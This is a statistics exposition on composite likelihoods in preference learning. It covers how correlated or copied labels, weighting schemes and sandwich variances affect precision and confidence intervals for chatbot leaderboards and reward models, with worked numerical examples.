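In one example from the literature, three normally distributed measurements have the same unknown mean. The first two have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The third is independent of both and has variance $\sigma^2$. A composite likelihood that treats the first two as independent estimates the mean by their average, with variance $(1+\rho)/2$. With $\sigma^2=2$, adding the third measurement to this composite likelihood changes the variance to $(10+8\rho)/25$, which is lower only if $\rho>-5/9$.

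At $\rho=-0.8$, for instance, adding the third measurement raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.144. The errors in the first two measurements mostly cancel, so their average is 20 times as precise as the third measurement. But the composite likelihood leaves out the correlation, so it gives the average only four times the weight of the third measurement. With the right weights, adding the third measurement would lower the variance to 0.095.

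Verdicts from one labeller are more likely to have positive correlations, and these can cause a similar loss when some responses have more parts than others. Suppose a per-part loss copies labels and fits one shared margin. There are 90 preference pairs with 10 parts each and 10 pairs with 200 parts each. The information in the estimate is equivalent to

$$\frac{\big(\sum_iT_i\big)^2}{\sum_iT_i^2}=\frac{2900^2}{409{,}000}\approx21$$

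labels of equal weight. Without the 10 long pairs it would be 90. Adding ten independent judgements therefore destroys more than three-quarters of the precision, because those ten judgements supply more than two-thirds of the terms in the loss. Dividing each pair's loss by its number of parts would restore the full 100.

Modelling larger pieces of the data can also reduce precision. In another example from Xu and colleagues, exactly one of four outcomes occurs, as when a labeller chooses a favourite from four responses. The first two outcomes have probability $\theta$ each, the third has probability $\theta/k$, and the fourth takes the remainder. The analyst can multiply separate models of the first three outcomes or joint models of each pair of them. With $k=5$ and $\theta=0.4$, Xu and colleagues' formulas give an efficiency of 92% for the separate models and 87% for the joint ones, even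 though the joint models contain some of the dependence that the separate models leave out. When $k$ is below 1, the joint models are more precise.

Even knowing more about the model can make a composite likelihood estimate less precise. Xu and colleagues consider normal measurements with the same variance and the same correlation between every pair. With three measurements and a correlation of −0.4, the pairwise estimate of the correlation has about 2.2 times as much variance when the measurements' variance is known as when it must be estimated. At positive correlations, knowing the measurements' variance makes the estimate more precise, as usual.

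### Conditional likelihoods for the next token

All these paradoxes require $H\neq J$. Xu and colleagues also describe a family of composite likelihoods for which the two matrices are always equal. Write the data as a sequence and model each item given everything before it, as a language model does with tokens:

$$\prod_{t\in M}f(y_t\mid y_{<t};\theta).$$

The set $M$ can contain any positions, as long as the analyst chooses them in advance. Given the earlier items, the score for a later item has mean zero. Those items already determine the score for an earlier item, so the product of the two scores also has mean zero, and the scores are uncorrelated. Training a correctly specified language model on every tenth token would therefore leave the usual standard errors valid, provided it still conditions on all the earlier tokens.

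The same applies to a labeller who judges steps in order, if the model for each verdict conditions on the earlier verdicts as well as the text. It does not apply to copied labels, even in a method such as TBPO where every comparison conditions on the preceding text, because that conditioning does not remove the dependence between labels. The label at the first position determines all the later copies, so given that label, their scores no longer average zero.

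When $H = J$, standard errors are easy to compute, but the estimate can still be imprecise. For example, the naive formula remains valid if a developer keeps only the first choice from each Plackett–Luce ranking. When the responses are equally good, that choice contains 39% of the information in a ranking of four responses and 14% in a ranking of nine.

### Weights that improve precision

Since weights that ignore the outcome do not bias correct components, an analyst can choose them for precision. Huang and Ferrari (2021), in *Fast Construction of Optimal Composite Likelihoods*, look for weights that bring the composite score as close as possible to the score of the full likelihood. Let $C$ be the matrix of covariances between the component scores. For a single parameter, the best weights $w$ solve

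$$C\,w=\mathrm{diag}(C),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(C)$ is the vector of the component variances. With $T$ verdicts that all have correlation $\rho$, each weight is $1/(1+(T-1)\rho)$. This is 1 for independent verdicts and falls as they overlap. For exact copies the equation has many solutions, and in all of them the weights add up to 1, so a label counts once however many copies a developer makes.

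The copies also make $C$ singular, so it has no inverse. Huang and Ferrari point out that estimates of $C$ are often singular in practice, either because some scores are strongly correlated or because there are more components than data. The common alternative, giving every component a weight of 1, inflates the variance when many scores are correlated. Their method penalizes the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero and keeps only the most informative components. Some remaining weights can be negative, unlike in the usual definition of a composite likelihood.

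For clustered data, Varin and colleagues report simpler rules for weighting the pairs of observations in a cluster of size $n$. A weight of $1/(n-1)$ suits independent observations, and $1/(n(n-1))$ is best under very strong dependence. Joe and Lee proposed a compromise, $1/[(n-1)(1+0.5(n-1))]$, that works well across a range of models. Its second factor has the same form as the weight for equally correlated verdicts with $\rho=0.5$. The best weight also depends on which parameter the analyst wants to estimate.

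InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs in each ranking, which can reduce precision. Suppose half the prompts have four responses and half have nine, all nearly equal in quality, and the reward is linear in features that vary equally across both groups. The most precise weight for each pair in a ranking of $K$ responses is proportional to $H/J$, or $3/(K+1)$. A pair from a ranking of nine should therefore count half as much as a pair from a ranking of four, but under InstructGPT's rule it counts one-sixth as much. Under these assumptions, InstructGPT's rule has 75% of the precision of the best weights, while weighting all pairs equally has 94%. OpenAI wanted prompts to count equally, which may still be the better choice if the reward model is misspecified, because the weights then affect what it converges to.

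The other change is to the weights within a ranking. When the responses are equally good, the pairs from a choice among $n$ remaining responses have a total score $n/2$ times the score of that choice in the full likelihood. In a ranking of nine, the first choice therefore counts 4.5 times as much as the last, although the full likelihood counts them equally. Giving the pairs from each choice a weight of $2/n$ removes this factor and raises the efficiency to 100% for equally good responses. For the gap between X and Z, with strengths 4 and 1, it raises the efficiency from 95.5% to 99.2%. These weights meet Zhao and Xia's condition for the Plackett–Luce model, but they would bias the estimate if the noise in labellers' judgements were normal. A gain of a few per cent in precision may not justify that risk.

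### Confidence intervals for leaderboards

Chiang and colleagues already use the sandwich formula to rank chatbots. They fit one Bradley–Terry score per chatbot, and by January 2024 they had more than 50 chatbots and about 240,000 votes. They define a chatbot's score as the pseudo-true value, which minimises the expected loss, without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. They cite Huber and White for the result that the sandwich variance remains valid for this value.

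That value depends on how often each pair of models appears, and they also correct for this. The website shows some pairs more often than others, so they weight each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. The scores then converge to what they would be if every pair appeared equally often.

Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich intervals with bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the model to resampled votes, and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. A model's published rank is 1 plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Chiang and colleagues widen the intervals so that these comparisons are valid for all models at once. With high probability, no model then gets a worse rank than its true one.

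In simulations, the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should, whatever the number of models. Each simulation had only 20 trials, and the votes came from a true Bradley–Terry model, so the simulations test the calculation but not how the intervals behave when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or votes depend on each other. The variance appears to treat votes as independent. This may be nearly harmless because users cast only 2.7 votes on average, but some cast far more. Chiang and colleagues sampled normal users from people with at least 50 votes when they tested methods for detecting abnormal voting.

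A ranking with narrow confidence intervals can still be sensitive to small changes in the data, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) warns in its title. Suppose one model beats another in 502,000 of a million independent votes. The lead is four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but removing 4,000 of the winner's votes, 0.4% of the total, would produce a tie. Standard errors measure how much the result would vary across new samples from the same voters. If a small group of voters is unrepresentative or dishonest, sensitivity to removing a few votes is the more relevant measure.

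### Reward models

A leaderboard has a few dozen parameters and thousands of votes for each. Reward models are harder, but the formulas still apply to their last layer. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common design in which a language model turns a prompt and response into a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$, and a reward head computes $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. If the features are fixed, fitting $\eta$ is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. For two new responses whose features differ by $z$, the standard error of the reward gap is

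$$\sqrt{\frac1n\,z^{\top}H^{-1}JH^{-1}z}.$$

The head has 768 weights for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Matrices of this size are manageable, but estimating them can require more independent groups than the data provide. Grouping the Anthropic data by its 143 users would give an estimate of $J$ with a rank of at most 142. With 4,096 weights, most directions in the feature space would then appear to have no uncertainty. A developer could first reduce the features to a few dozen, or group by pair and risk intervals that are too narrow.

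Recent papers prove results of this kind for reward models. *PILAF* (2025), which studies how to choose responses for labelling, shows that the fitted parameters have approximately normal errors if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward model can express the true reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also allows for differences between annotators. It estimates the reward parameters $\theta$ jointly with parameters $\gamma$ for those differences, and derives confidence intervals for the rewards. The variance includes an adjustment, $\mathcal I_{\theta\gamma}\mathcal I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\mathcal I_{\gamma\theta}$, for the information about $\theta$ that is lost by also estimating $\gamma$. Both results assume a correct model of single comparisons, so neither covers copied labels.

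Large networks violate the assumptions in several ways:

- Many settings of the weights give the same rewards, so $H$ is singular and has no inverse. Marlin and de Freitas (2012), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Deterministic Estimators for Discrete Energy-Based Models*, note that it is generally impossible to establish consistency for such models without further restrictions. *PILAF*'s theorem assumes that the parameters converge to the true ones.
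- Developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. The sandwich formula describes the point where the scores add up to zero, and *PILAF* likewise requires the gradient to be almost zero.
- Most pairs have only one label, and a large network can fit nearly all of them. Each score is proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability, so the scores shrink towards zero and the estimate of $J$ shrinks with them, however noisy the labels were.
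- The full matrices are too large to store. For 7 billion weights, each would have 49 quintillion entries.

Treating the features as fixed avoids most of these problems, but the resulting interval omits the uncertainty from training them. The interval will probably be too narrow if the same labels trained both the features and the head. Zhu and colleagues list valid bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

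A reliable measure of uncertainty would be useful in training. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible responses where choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any dataset size $n$, because the estimate for a response that rarely appears in the data can be far too high. They prove that choosing by a lower confidence bound makes the loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If a developer copied each label to 100 parts and computed the bounds with the naive formula, the allowance for uncertainty would be ten times too small, and rarely seen responses would again be rated too highly.

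### Accurate intervals for the wrong value

The sandwich variance measures how far an estimate is likely to be from its pseudo-true value, so it does not include any gap between that value and the truth. In the earlier example, the opener "Great question!" has a true margin of −1, but copied labels give it a fitted margin of 1.35. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the sandwich interval runs from 1.20 to 1.51. The interval is correct in that most repetitions of the study would give a similar value, and ten times as many labels would only narrow it around 1.35.
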